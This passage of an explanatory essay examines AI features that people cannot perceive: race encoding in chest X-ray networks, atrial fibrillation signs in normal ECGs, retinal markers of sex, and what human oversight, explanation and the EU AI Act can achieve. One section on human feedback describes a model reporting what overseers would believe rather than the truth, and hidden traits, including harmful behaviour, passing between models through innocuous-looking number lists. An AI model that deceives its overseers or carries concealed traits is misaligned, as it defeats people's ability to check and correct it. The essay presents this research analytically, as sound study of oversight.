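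Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, make a stronger case that networks use the demographic information they encode. They trained 3,456 networks on the Boston X-rays, with different tasks, methods and settings. For each network, they measured how well a simple program could recover age, sex or race from its internal numbers, and how much the rate of wrongly calling ill patients healthy differed between groups. Networks that encoded more demographic information tended to have larger gaps between groups. The correlation was 0.71 for race when the task was detecting fluid around the lungs, and 0.82 for age when the task was deciding whether an X-ray showed any abnormality.

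This correlation could arise because some training settings increase both encoding and unequal errors. Yang and colleagues also say that a network can encode an attribute without using it. Their removal experiments are better evidence than the correlation because they deliberately changed the encoding. One method penalises a network whenever a second program can recover the attribute from the network's internal numbers. This method and another, which gives more weight to the worst-served group, closed a 20-percentage-point gap between old and young patients in missed cases of enlarged heart, with similar overall accuracy.

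Evidence of unequal errors predates both studies. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI* builds on *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, which found that X-ray classifiers more often missed illness in Black patients. Sutariya and Petersen add that such differences tend to disappear after controlling for age, sex and the mix of diseases. That weakens the case that race itself caused them, but missed illness harms patients whatever the cause. Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge that they established no new disparities, yet write that models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes by race. Their experiments don't support that claim, because they tested whether networks can recognise race, not whether diagnostic networks use it.

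Whether a program's use of a patient's group causes harm can also depend on the threshold for flagging disease. Suppose that at every hospital 20% of group A and 10% of group B have a disease. Six in seven ill patients and one in seven healthy patients have a certain sign in the lung. If the sign is present, the chance of disease is 60% in group A and 40% in group B. A program that knows the group and picks the likelier answer will call everyone in group B healthy. It misses every ill patient in group B and one in seven in group A, although no other rule based on the same information is right more often. If the program instead flags anyone whose chance of disease is above 30%, it flags every patient with the sign and misses one in seven ill patients in each group. It still uses the group to calculate the chance, but it no longer misses a larger share of ill patients in group B.

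Using a patient's attributes is sometimes clearly beneficial. Yang and colleagues give the example of breast cancer, where a program should take sex into account to the extent that it affects the risk.

### Removing the signal, then changing hospitals

Networks that Yang and colleagues made fair on the Boston data did not reliably stay fair on other data. Across 16 combinations of disease and attribute, smaller gaps between groups in Boston went with larger gaps elsewhere in five cases, and only weakly with smaller gaps in another three. Choosing the network that encoded the attribute least gave fairer results elsewhere, on average, than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. This supports removing the encoded attribute as a precaution, but less firmly for race than for age or sex, because only two of the six X-ray datasets record race and the networks trained in Boston could be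 tested for fairness by race at just one other site.

Some tasks also involved a trade-off between two kinds of fairness. When networks judged whether an X-ray showed any abnormality, those with smaller gaps between groups in missed illness had larger gaps in the accuracy of their probabilities. A doctor who relies on the stated probability might prefer a network whose probabilities are similarly accurate for every group.

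Sutariya and Petersen tried simpler remedies. They trained diagnostic networks on Boston X-rays cropped to a box around the lungs, or masked to leave little besides the lungs, then tested the networks on X-rays from Stanford. The gap in the table is the average difference in diagnostic AUC between racial groups.

| X-rays at Stanford | AUC for race | AUC for disease | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
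| Unchanged | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Cropped | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| Masked | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |

Masking removed the most racial information but left the gap as large as before and made diagnosis worse. Cropping reduced the gap slightly and barely worsened diagnosis. On the Boston test images, however, neither method made much difference to race recognition, and cropping slightly widened the gap. The effects are small, and the gaps are reported without margins of error, but they show why a lower score for encoding race can't replace a measurement of harm.

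The AUCs for race are also far below the 0.94 to 0.99 that Gichoya and colleagues reported for networks trained to detect race. The networks here were trained to detect disease and kept only some of the racial information. The higher AUCs show how much racial information a diagnostic network could use, but probably overstate how much it does use.

### Applying the three definitions

| Definition of a shortcut | Sign of atrial fibrillation in a normal rhythm | Race signal used to diagnose disease |
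|---|---|---|
| Fails when conditions change | No at the outside hospitals tested, though much weaker among people of similar age | Yes, if the link between race and the disease vanishes or reverses at an intended hospital |
| People can't perceive it | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong origin | No if it comes from the atria, yes if it comes from treatment | Yes, since the disease does not produce the signal |

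Race usually counts as a shortcut under all three definitions. Yang and colleagues suggest that race may affect these diseases indirectly, for instance through people's economic circumstances, and that the effect can vary with place and time. A diagnostic program that relies on race is therefore likely to be used at a hospital where the relation is different. If the relation is the same at every intended hospital, as in the example of groups A and B, race is a legitimate signal under the first definition but still a shortcut under the other two. Counting cases by race at each hospital would show whether the relation is stable, but most of these datasets don't record race.

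Even if the signal were stable, that would not be enough to decide whether a program should use it. In the example, using the signal did harm at one cut-off and none at another, though the signal and its origin stayed the same. None of the three definitions includes harm, so a hospital also has to count missed illnesses in each group at the cut-off it intends to use.

It is easier to find out whether the racial trace comes from patients' bodies or from the way staff take X-rays. X-raying people twice for a study would expose them to extra radiation, but the Boston collection already holds 377,110 images of 65,379 patients. Researchers could compare images of the same person taken from different positions or with different settings. The patient's recorded race is the same in each, so if a network's prediction changes with the settings, it depends partly on them. Hospitals would also learn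 whether standardising their procedures could remove much of the trace.

The perceptual definition is the only one that rules out the atrial fibrillation signal outright. Measuring the network's accuracy can't resolve that disagreement, because the definition doesn't depend on accuracy. Under this definition, the signal would become legitimate only if cardiologists learned to see the pattern, which seems a poor reason to change anyone's care.

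The sign's origin matters more, and it complicates the definition. If scarred atria cause both the altered P wave and the later atrial fibrillation, then the altered P wave is not an effect of atrial fibrillation. A rule that accepted only effects of the labelled condition would therefore reject a sign that cardiologists would find useful.

To separate scarring from treatment, researchers could follow people from before their first episode until after they start taking drugs, scanning their hearts throughout. If the network's score rises with damage to the atria before anyone prescribes a drug, the sign comes from the heart. If the score jumps when treatment begins, part of the reported accuracy is of no use for screening. *Clinical and Echocardiographic Factors Associated With AI‐Estimated Atrial Fibrillation Likelihood* compares the network's scores with ultrasound measurements, but in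 patients who already have a diagnosis.

Because the result was weak among people of similar age, a different comparison is needed. Researchers could monitor people of the same age with similar clinical risk scores, half with high scores from the network and half with low ones. Any difference in new cases between the two groups would then come from something in the recording that the doctor did not already know. Only a randomised trial can show whether finding these cases leads to fewer strokes.

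## What human oversight loses when the evidence is invisible

When a program warns of atrial fibrillation based on an ECG that looks normal, a cardiologist can't check the warning by looking at the ECG again. The cardiologist can still order a heart monitor, find out how often such warnings are wrong, or stop using the program. Only some of the tasks involved in oversight depend on seeing what the program responded to.

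| Task | Does the reviewer need to perceive the feature? | What else the task needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing one decision | Yes, to check its grounds | Independent evidence about the case |
| Explaining it to the person affected | Only to show what the system responded to | Error rates, and reasons for acting on the result |
| Predicting where the system will fail | No, but somebody has to know what the feature depends on | Tests under changed conditions |
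| Correcting the system | No, but somebody has to suspect the right cause | Data in which the misleading correlation is absent |
| Stopping it | No | A measurement that reveals the failure, and authority to act |

In *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, Ratti and Zuchowski imagine a program that recognises COVID-19 from symptoms such as a lost sense of smell. As the virus mutates, those symptoms become less common. Someone who knows that the program relies on them can predict that it will get worse, but other users will find out from its mistakes. People can make such a prediction even about a feature nobody can see, such as the scanner's trace, if they know the program relies on it.

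People can also correct the program without seeing the trace. A hospital can retrain it on images in which scanner and disease are unrelated, but only if somebody suspects the scanner. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) quotes the computer scientist Judea Pearl's complaint that when deep learning fails, "you don't have a clue about what went wrong".

People can easily stop a system once they know it is failing. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a sepsis prediction program that hundreds of US hospitals installed before anyone had evaluated it independently. An evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors could read the hospital records the program used, but they saw its alerts one patient at a time, which told them little about its overall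 error rate.

### Reviewing one case at a time

Case-by-case review arguably fails for invisible features, because a reviewer who can't see what a decision is based on has to judge the case on other evidence. The reviewer can then agree with the system, or override it for reasons unrelated to the feature it used. Either way, no one has checked whether the system found a sign of disease or a trace of the scanner.

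Suppose a program classifies 90% of scans correctly, a doctor classifies 80% correctly, and their errors are independent. The two disagree on 26 scans in every 100, and the program is right on 18 of those. Accuracy is 80% if the doctor always overrides the program and 90% if the doctor never does, in which case the doctor contributes nothing.

The doctor can do better by knowing when to trust the visible evidence. Say the doctor feels sure about a quarter of the scans and is right about 95% of those, compared with 75% of the rest. Overriding the program only when sure gives

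$$0.25\times0.95+0.75\times0.90\approx 91\%$$

So review helps only a little. If the doctor could see the evidence behind each answer and use it to catch half of the program's errors, without rejecting any correct answers, accuracy would rise to 95%.

This calculation assumes the doctor forms an independent opinion, but people often don't when a machine has already given an answer. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The effect in a clinic may be much smaller, because the suggestions were wrong in 12 of the 40 test cases, far more often than a real product's would be, and no patient's care depended on the ratings.

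Radiologists can also become less careful when a program flags nothing. In a study of ten British breast-screening readers, which Sánchez also covers, the readers found a median of 71% of certain cancers by themselves, but 39% when they used a program that failed to mark those cancers. The study was small and deliberately included many program errors. Still, the readers in both experiments could see the images, so making a feature visible doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will check it.

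### What an explanation can convey

Patients may want to know why a program reached its answer, and doctors may want to know this too before acting on it. Ilyas and colleagues claim that an explanation can't be both meaningful and faithful while a model relies on non-robust features. They inferred this from their findings about such features and didn't test it.

The claim is too broad as stated, because a cat's whiskers are a non-robust feature that anyone can understand. It is more plausible for features people can't understand. Suppose a program adds up the evidence for a disease, with visible features contributing +2 and an invisible feature contributing −3. The total is −1, so the program answers "healthy". An explanation that listed only the visible features would be easy to follow, but it would support the opposite answer.

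Even then, people may be able to explain something about the invisible feature. A doctor might truthfully tell a patient that the program responds to the end of the P wave, that it gives the same result when another machine makes the recording, and how often it is wrong. This wouldn't describe the pattern itself, but it would help the patient decide what to do. It also partly answers Buckner's worry that people can't use their own perception to certify where such features come from.

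Mouton and colleagues showed a scan of a right kidney to an adversarially trained network and a normal one, then compared their saliency maps (heat maps). The adversarially trained network's map concentrated on anatomy relevant to the kidney and hardly changed when they perturbed the scan slightly. The normal network's map looked almost like noise and changed a great deal.

This is one illustrative scan, and the comparison isn't quite even, because the perturbation changed which organ the normal network predicted. Its second map explains a different prediction, so we should expect the map to change somewhat. The maps also show how sensitive the prediction is to each pixel, which may differ from what the network normally relies on.

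A noisy map can still be accurate. Ilyas and colleagues prove, for classes that follow bell curves, that adversarial training can bring a classifier's sensitivity closer to the visible difference between the classes. In the earlier example with two measurements, the first averages ±0.02 and the second ±1, so nearly all of the difference between the classes is in the second. But the ordinary classifier is 200 times as sensitive to a given change in the first, because that measurement varies so little within each class. Its direction of greatest sensitivity is about 89 degrees away from the direction in which the classes differ. Adversarial training at the strength used in that example ($1/\lambda=0.01$) reduces the angle to about 60 degrees. The map becomes more readable because training has changed the classifier, which now makes less use of its best measurement.

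Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, object to relying on heat maps at all. A heat map comes from another computation that users can't follow, so they now have to trust that computation as well. This is a good reason not to take a map at face value, but people can test a map without understanding how a computer produced it. If blanking out the highlighted region leaves the answer the same, and blanking out another region changes it, something is wrong with the map. (Blanking can itself confuse a network, so the test isn't perfect.)

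Much of what a patient needs to discuss doesn't depend on the features. Durán and Jongsma imagine a program that warns of a dangerous infection in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. The parents can discuss that choice without knowing how the program detected the risk.

Oversight gets harder when the program recommends a treatment. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, point out that a recommendation for chemotherapy may contain a hidden judgement about how much pain a longer life is worth. If nobody can inspect the basis of the recommendation, the patient may not be able to tell whose values it reflects. Durán and Jongsma propose that the program offer a ranked list of treatments with their risks. That would give the patient a choice, but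 the ranking could contain the same judgement.

### Whether tested reliability is enough

Durán and Jongsma defend *computational reliabilism*, the view that people are justified in believing a program's results if the program reliably produces trustworthy ones. A doctor could then trust a calculated dose of chemotherapy without following the calculation. The evidence for reliability comes from comparing the program's results with known answers and experimental data, testing how robust they are, reviewing the program's record of use, and consulting experts.

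Ratti and Zuchowski trace a related argument to the philosopher Alex John London, who compares medical AI to drugs. Doctors often don't know why a drug works, but a randomised trial can show that it does. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. Explanations can also mislead. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was wrong. On this view, rejecting the more accurate program because nobody can explain it would lead to more wrong diagnoses.

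Véliz and colleagues accept part of this, but doubt that the comparison with aspirin is of much use. Aspirin works the same way from year to year, whereas developers change their programs and many programs change as they receive new data. They also find Durán and Jongsma inconsistent, because the two present reliability as an alternative to transparency (access to a program's inner workings) but elsewhere call transparency necessary for establishing reliability.

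Ratti and Zuchowski think the comparison with drugs is a useful source of methods but doesn't prove that the same trials will work for AI. Besides running trials, drug developers find out which dose suits which patients and under what conditions the drug stops working. Ratti and Zuchowski want AI developers to compile a similar record for each program, covering its training data, equipment, users, performance and intended uses. A hospital could then compare its own conditions with those in the record and might find that nobody had tested the program with its scanner, though the comparison wouldn't reveal an invisible feature.

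An accurate model also helps patients only if doctors use it well. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those who could consult the language model GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who couldn't, while the model alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests that the physicians couldn't easily tell when to accept its advice, although the trial didn't test this. GPT-4 dates from 2023, but doctors could well have the same problem with better models.

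Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that an assessment of a system's reliability has to include the people who use it and the ethical stakes. They think such an assessment usually requires a division of labour organised by institutions. This seems right for invisible features, because a single doctor cannot inspect the feature or collect enough cases to measure how well it works.

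The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Durán and Jongsma agree that trusting a result isn't enough to justify acting on it, and they want people to stay involved in decisions. Reliability seems a sufficient reason to believe a result under the conditions researchers have tested. An explanation is most useful outside those conditions, where there is no track record and someone has to guess whether the feature will still work.

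### Checking a system by its outcomes

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that shows how well outcome checks can work. Nearly 106,000 Swedish women were randomly assigned to have their mammograms read with or without AI. Radiologists used standard double reading for the group without AI. For the other group, an AI program assigned each examination to one reading or two and helped the radiologists find cancers.

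Screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group. The remaining cancers were *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last round. In both groups, screening correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. The trial doesn't show which features the program used or whether radiologists could see them, but its result doesn't depend on this.

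The higher percentage came mostly from finding more cancers at screening. According to Sánchez, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could be due to chance. If the AI group had also had 1.76, its detection rate would have been

$$\frac{6.4}{6.4+1.76}\approx 78\%$$

which is most of the way from 73.8% to 80.5%. Some of the additional cancers might never have caused symptoms, and finding those would raise the percentage without helping anyone. Sánchez notes that the trial measured neither this kind of overdiagnosis nor deaths. Unnecessary treatment is hard to notice in ordinary practice too. As Véliz and colleagues point out, a woman who has had a harmless tumour removed looks like a success, and it takes a randomised trial to reveal the pattern.

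Rare failures can go undetected even in a trial of this size. Suppose an invisible feature made the program miss one more cancer per 10,000 women. That would add about five interval cancers to the roughly 82 in the AI group, far too few to distinguish from chance.

Durán discusses a version of this problem from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who argues that a single grave error can undermine trust in a program even if it hardly affects its average accuracy, as when a usually accurate face-recognition program places an innocent person at a crime scene. Durán replies that such errors arise when some check on the program was missing, incorrect or inadequate, so better checks can protect the case for trusting it. He gives the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch because software from an older rocket couldn't store the new rocket's higher horizontal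 speed. Engineers could have caught that error by examining the code, since they knew what the number stood for, but when a feature is invisible, nobody may know which check is missing.

A trial also covers only the conditions in which it took place. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection rose with AI from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings in Denmark, and from 5.7 to 6.7 in Germany. Neither study assigned women at random, but they make it less likely that the Swedish result depends on something peculiar to Sweden. They can't show how the AI will perform if conditions change later. Véliz and colleagues imagine a program that correctly rates doubtful scans as more serious for patients who live near a toxic factory. When the factory closes and the risk disappears, the program keeps giving those patients' scans the higher rating, which is now wrong.

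Feedback on such changes can be slow. The Swedish trial enrolled women between April 2021 and December 2022, and its results on interval cancers appeared in January 2026. A developer that updated its program every year would have released about three new versions between the last enrolment and publication. Hospitals can learn much sooner how many cancers a program finds, but that figure doesn't include the cancers it misses.

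### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, watch for anomalies, and remain aware that they may rely on it too much. They must also be able to interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely.

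Nothing in this list requires anyone to perceive the features behind an output. The duty to interpret the output comes closest, and the article mentions taking available interpretation tools into account. A program that uses an invisible sign could therefore comply, but only if its overseers understood its limitations well enough, which is hard when nobody knows what the sign depends on. The freedom to override an output is easier to provide, but the calculation with the doctor and the scans suggests it may not improve accuracy much.

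Article 86 gives some people affected by a high-risk system's output the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An account of the procedure might meet this requirement without describing every feature, but it is not yet clear how much detail courts will expect.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The 2027 date is for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and the 2028 date is for AI in products that have their own EU safety rules.

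### Human feedback and hidden signals

Many developers train general-purpose systems on people's judgements. People compare two answers, and a program learns a score $r$ that predicts their choices, usually with the formula

$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

The developers want $r$ to measure something like honesty. If a feature that people can't perceive has the same value as honesty in every answer they compare, both predict their choices equally well, so the feedback can't distinguish between the two.

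A few comparisons in which the stand-in favours the wrong answer may do little to steer training towards honesty. Suppose this happens in one comparison out of 1,000, and people make mistakes in 5% of comparisons. Honesty then predicts 95% of their choices and the stand-in predicts 94.91%, so training favours honesty only slightly. Developers could write more answers in which honesty and the stand-in favour different answers, but if they can't perceive the stand-in, they don't know what to vary.

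More comparisons won't help if people are wrong whenever the two differ. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe such a case in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, using a thought experiment about a program that guards a diamond. People judge whether the diamond is safe by looking at a camera picture. Their answers can't distinguish a program that reports where the diamond is from one that predicts what a person would believe after seeing the picture. If a thief puts a convincing photograph in front of the camera, the two programs give different reports, and people would reward the wrong one.

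Text can also carry signals that people don't notice. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, instructed a language model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed any output that was not in the required number format, then trained a second copy of the original model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% afterwards. In another experiment, the numbers came from a model that had learned harmful behaviour. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but a copy trained on the rest still gave harmful answers to almost 10% of neutral questions.

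Their explanation depends on the two models starting with the same internal settings. Let $d$ be the small change that made the first model love owls, and let $J$ describe how a model's outputs respond to small changes in its settings. When the copy takes a small training step towards the first model's outputs, its settings move by $\eta J^{\top}J\,d$, where $\eta$ is the size of the step (assuming that training minimises the squared difference between outputs). The part of that movement in the direction of $d$ is proportional to

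$$d\cdot\big(\eta J^{\top}J\,d\big)=\eta\,\lVert Jd\rVert^2\ \ge\ 0$$

Imitating the first model's outputs never moves the copy away from that model, whatever the outputs are about, and usually moves it closer. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different origins, which suggests that the numbers had no general meaning related to owls. In this respect, the signal is more like interference inside a network than a sign of disease in an ECG.

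*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the transfer and traced it to a small share of positions in the text where models with different preferences would have written different numbers. Leaving those positions out of training removed most of the effect. The effect was also fragile, since small changes such as paraphrasing the prompts removed most of it too. The main lesson for oversight is that reading the training data may not reveal what a model will learn from it, even if every character is visible.

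### Whether machines and people form the same concepts

These problems would be easier to manage if capable systems tended to form the same concepts as people. The *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which the researcher John Wentworth set out in 2021, predicts that they will. A litre of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but its temperature and pressure convey nearly everything about them that matters at a distance. In general, if $X$ is the detailed state of a system and $Y$ is something far away from it, there is often a short summary $F(X)$ for which

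$$P(Y\mid X)\approx P\big(Y\mid F(X)\big)$$

Wentworth's hypothesis is that many kinds of learner will discover roughly the same summaries, and that these are the concepts people use every day.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) reports some support for convergence. It compares which items different models treat as similar, and finds that better language models agree more with vision models. But the agreement reached only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is the maximum, and the paper leaves open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

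Machines can also agree with each other without agreeing with people. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that separately trained networks learn similar non-robust features, which would mean they agree on patterns that people don't use. Reznik and colleagues' robust classifiers, which should depend less on such patterns, still matched people's choices less often than other people did. Most of this evidence comes from narrowly trained image classifiers, though, and a system that learns about the world in many ways might have more use for human concepts.

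People can also share a concept with a network without being able to perceive the cue it uses. Cardiologists know what a scarred atrium is, although they can't recognise one in a normal-looking ECG. If a network had the same concept, it might be able to report "scarred atrium" so that they could check with another instrument, much as chess players have learned some ideas from a program. But "which scanner took this image" is also a simple concept that people understand, and the scanner affects every pixel. A network could share both concepts with its users and still base its diagnosis on the scanner.

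## Restricting models to visible features, or making hidden features visible

When a model relies on a feature people can't see, developers can restrict the model to visible features, or researchers can translate the hidden feature into something people can recognise. Restricting the model usually makes it somewhat less accurate, while translation may explain only a small part of what the model does.

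### Adversarial training as an imposed preference

Ordinary training looks for network settings $\theta$ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for settings that keep the average loss small after an attacker has changed every image in the most damaging permitted way:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} L_\theta(x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

In practice, the algorithm alternates between perturbing each training image in a way that increases the network's error and adjusting the network to do better on the perturbed images.

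For a classifier that only multiplies pixel values by weights $w$ and adds a constant $b$, the inner part has an exact solution. The classifier is right when its margin $y(w\cdot x+b)$ is positive. An attacker who can move the image by a total distance of $\varepsilon$ does most damage by moving it directly against the weights, which leaves a margin of

$$y(w\cdot x+b)-\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert$$

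The penalty $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert$ depends on the weights, on how far the attacker may move an image, and on how the developer measures that distance, but not on the images or their labels.

In the earlier example with two measurements, the first averages ±0.02 and the second ±1, so a classifier needs a weight of 50 on the first or 1 on the second to get an average margin of 1. If the attacker can move the image by 0.04, the penalty is 2 for the first measurement and 0.04 for the second. This lowers the average margin to −1 for the first and 0.96 for the second, although the first is the better predictor on unaltered images.

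The developer's choice of distance therefore acts as a preference for some features over others. Ilyas and colleagues draw the same lesson from their result for classes that follow bell curves, where adversarial training makes a classifier treat its least variable measurements as noisier than they are.

This preference doesn't always reduce accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues also describe a similar setting in which one rule is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile rule, and only adversarial training finds the robust one. On real images, however, accuracy has fallen. It dropped by 2 to 12 points on the ordinary medical images in Mouton's experiments, and Subramanian and colleagues report that it falls gradually on ImageNet as adversarial training gets stronger.

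The features that remain are not especially human either. Of the 76 networks in Subramanian's experiment, noise disrupted an adversarially trained one over the widest band of frequencies, almost six octaves compared with one for people. Stronger adversarial training widened the band further. The researchers caution that removing frequencies from a picture can give different results from adding noise to them. But the finding fits the evidence that adversarially trained networks rely more on backgrounds and often disagree with people about ambiguous pictures. Ilyas and colleagues think robust and understandable models will need human assumptions built into their training. A limit on pixel changes is a crude version of such an assumption, since it reflects very little of how people see.

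### Filtering out fine detail

Wang, Oramas and Tuytelaars (2021) argue in *Towards Human-Understandable Visual Explanations* that a heat map can't make sense to people if the network uses only features that people can't perceive. They therefore smooth away one kind of imperceptible feature, fine detail, with a filter that preserves edges, which people see well.

They first tested the filter on an artificial task using 20,000 photographs of faces. In half of the photographs, they slightly darkened rows of pixels at regular intervals and pasted a small white square in a random place. Either cue was enough to identify these photographs. The unfiltered network was always right, but its heat map scored 0.00 for overlap with the square, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Filtering lowered accuracy to 99.8%, raised the overlap with the square to 0.27, and reduced the overlap with the striped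 area from 0.18 to 0.01. The network had evidently switched to the visible cue, though its heat map still outlined the square poorly.

The real task was to tell photographs of people from faces made by StyleGAN, an image generator.

| Training images | Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 99.97% |
| Filtered | Filtered | 98.57% |
| Original | Filtered | 50.00% |

A loss of 1.4 percentage points sounds small, but the error rate rose from 3 in 10,000 to 143 in 10,000. The last row shows how heavily the original network depended on fine detail, since smoothing the images reduced it to guessing. (It may simply have given every smoothed image the same label.)

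Eighty-four people then compared the two networks' heat maps for fake faces and chose the ones closer to their own idea of why a face looked fake. About 82% mostly preferred the filtered network's maps, which in the published examples highlight odd teeth and mismatched earrings. After the survey, 73% felt they had become better at spotting fakes, but the study didn't test whether they had. Preferring a map also doesn't show that the network uses what the map highlights.

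A deletion test gives better evidence. Deleting the 20% of pixels that the filtered network's map ranked highest reduced its accuracy almost to chance, while deleting the same number at random left it at around 75%. The original network was still about 99% accurate without its highest-ranked pixels, but random deletions reduced its accuracy to chance. The researchers explain that its cue was spread over the whole image, so scattered deletions destroyed it, while deletions in a few clumps left most of it intact. Heat maps are therefore a poor way to describe features that cover the whole image.

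Filtering also leaves other imperceptible features in place. The researchers mention that people can't tell very similar colours apart, but their filter deals only with fine detail. The visible cues aren't necessarily more dependable, either. Like the trace in the fine detail, odd teeth and mismatched earrings are flaws of a particular generator, and a better one might not produce them.

### Matching where people look

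Developers could also train a network to look where people look. If $M(x)$ is the network's heat map for an image and $H(x)$ is a map of where people look, the training loss could be

$$L+\lambda\,\lVert M(x)-H(x)\rVert^2$$

A larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to matching people and less to accuracy. This would make a classifier less likely to recognise cows by the pasture around them, because people asked to name the animal mostly look at it.

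The penalty controls which parts of an image the network uses, but not which features it uses within those parts. For example, networks can predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina. In the best-known study, heat maps highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, in 78% of a sample of images and the blood vessels in 71%. Eye doctors examine the same structures but cannot tell the patient's sex from them. A network could therefore focus on much the same areas as the doctors and still rely on a feature that none of them had noticed.

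### Teaching people to read the retina

That study, by Poplin and colleagues in 2018, used about 1.8 million training images. Its network predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97, according to Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*. Poplin's team also predicted risk factors for heart disease, including age, smoking and blood pressure. In *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) pointed out that nobody had yet replicated the result for sex. Korot, Pontikos, Liu and colleagues later came close, with an AUC of 0.93 from about 174,000 training images.

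Predicting sex has little medical use, because doctors already know it. But the labels are plentiful and reliable, and ophthalmologists initially could not do the task, so it is a good test of whether people can learn a feature from a network. Delavari and colleagues used four steps to look for markers that people could see.

1. They trained a network on 3,306 photographs of healthy eyes. Its AUC was 0.66 on one set of new photographs and 0.73 on another. A control network trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance.
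2. They studied the network's heat maps, along with photographs altered to look more male or more female to the network. These suggested 14 hypotheses, such as that men have more prominent blood vessels.
3. They measured the proposed differences in 100 new photographs and kept nine of the hypotheses.
4. They repeated the nine measurements on another 400 photographs. Five differences held up after a correction for the number of tests.

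Men's retinal vessels were longer in total than women's, had more branches and junctions, and covered more of the upper quarter of the retina on the temple side. The area around the optic disc was also darker in men. The network served only as a source of ideas, so these differences between men's and women's retinas hold whether or not the network uses them.

The differences were small. The gap in the number of branches fell from 1.07 standard deviations in the third step to 0.27 in the fourth. Effects often shrink when researchers pick out the largest ones from a small sample, which is why the fourth step was necessary. All 500 photographs came from one hospital's image database, which had also supplied some of the training images, so the markers still need to be tested on images from other hospitals.

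Delavari and colleagues then taught the markers to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal images. Participants saw a man's retina beside a woman's and tried to pick the man's. They judged 100 pairs before the training and 100 after it, without feedback. The training took about 15 minutes and consisted of a short presentation and 50 practice pairs with feedback.

| Group | Before | During practice | After |
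|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
| Non-experts | 52.0% | 80.2% | 66.2% |

Both groups learned something, and the ophthalmologists' experience with retinas gave them no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this to sexing day-old chicks, where beginners did as well as professionals once they were told what to look for. The drop after practice suggests that some of the learning depended on feedback or faded quickly, although the practice pairs may have been easier.

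The main weakness is that both groups received the same training, so the non-experts control for medical experience but not for the training itself. Participants could have learned a different cue from the 50 pairs with feedback. The small differences in the markers between men and women give some reason to suspect this. If a marker differs by $d$ standard deviations between men and women and follows a bell curve in each group, choosing by that marker alone is right $\Phi(d/\sqrt2)$ of the time. For the strongest of the five markers, with a difference of 0.30, this is 58%. If all five were independent, the best combination would reach about 65%, but three of them describe the same branching vessels, so the true limit is probably lower.

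The participants scored 66%. They may have used another cue as well, or the markers may have differed more in the test pairs than in the 400 photographs. A group that practised with feedback but never saw the presentation would help settle this. Researchers could also use pairs in which all five markers point to the wrong answer, since someone who relied on the markers would then do worse than chance.

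### Measuring what the markers leave out

Accuracy in this kind of two-way choice means the same as AUC, so the participants' 0.66 is on the same scale as Poplin's 0.97, although the photographs were different. Measured from 0.5, the participants achieved about a third of the network's advantage over guessing. But this comparison flatters the markers, because an AUC gets harder to raise as it approaches 1. It is more informative to convert each AUC into a distance between the two groups, in standard deviations:

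$$d=\sqrt2\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC})$$

If the scores follow bell curves, the squares of these distances add when independent cues are combined. The squared distance is 7.1 for the network (2.66²) and 0.34 for the participants (0.58²). On this scale, the participants had learned about 5% of what the network could use.

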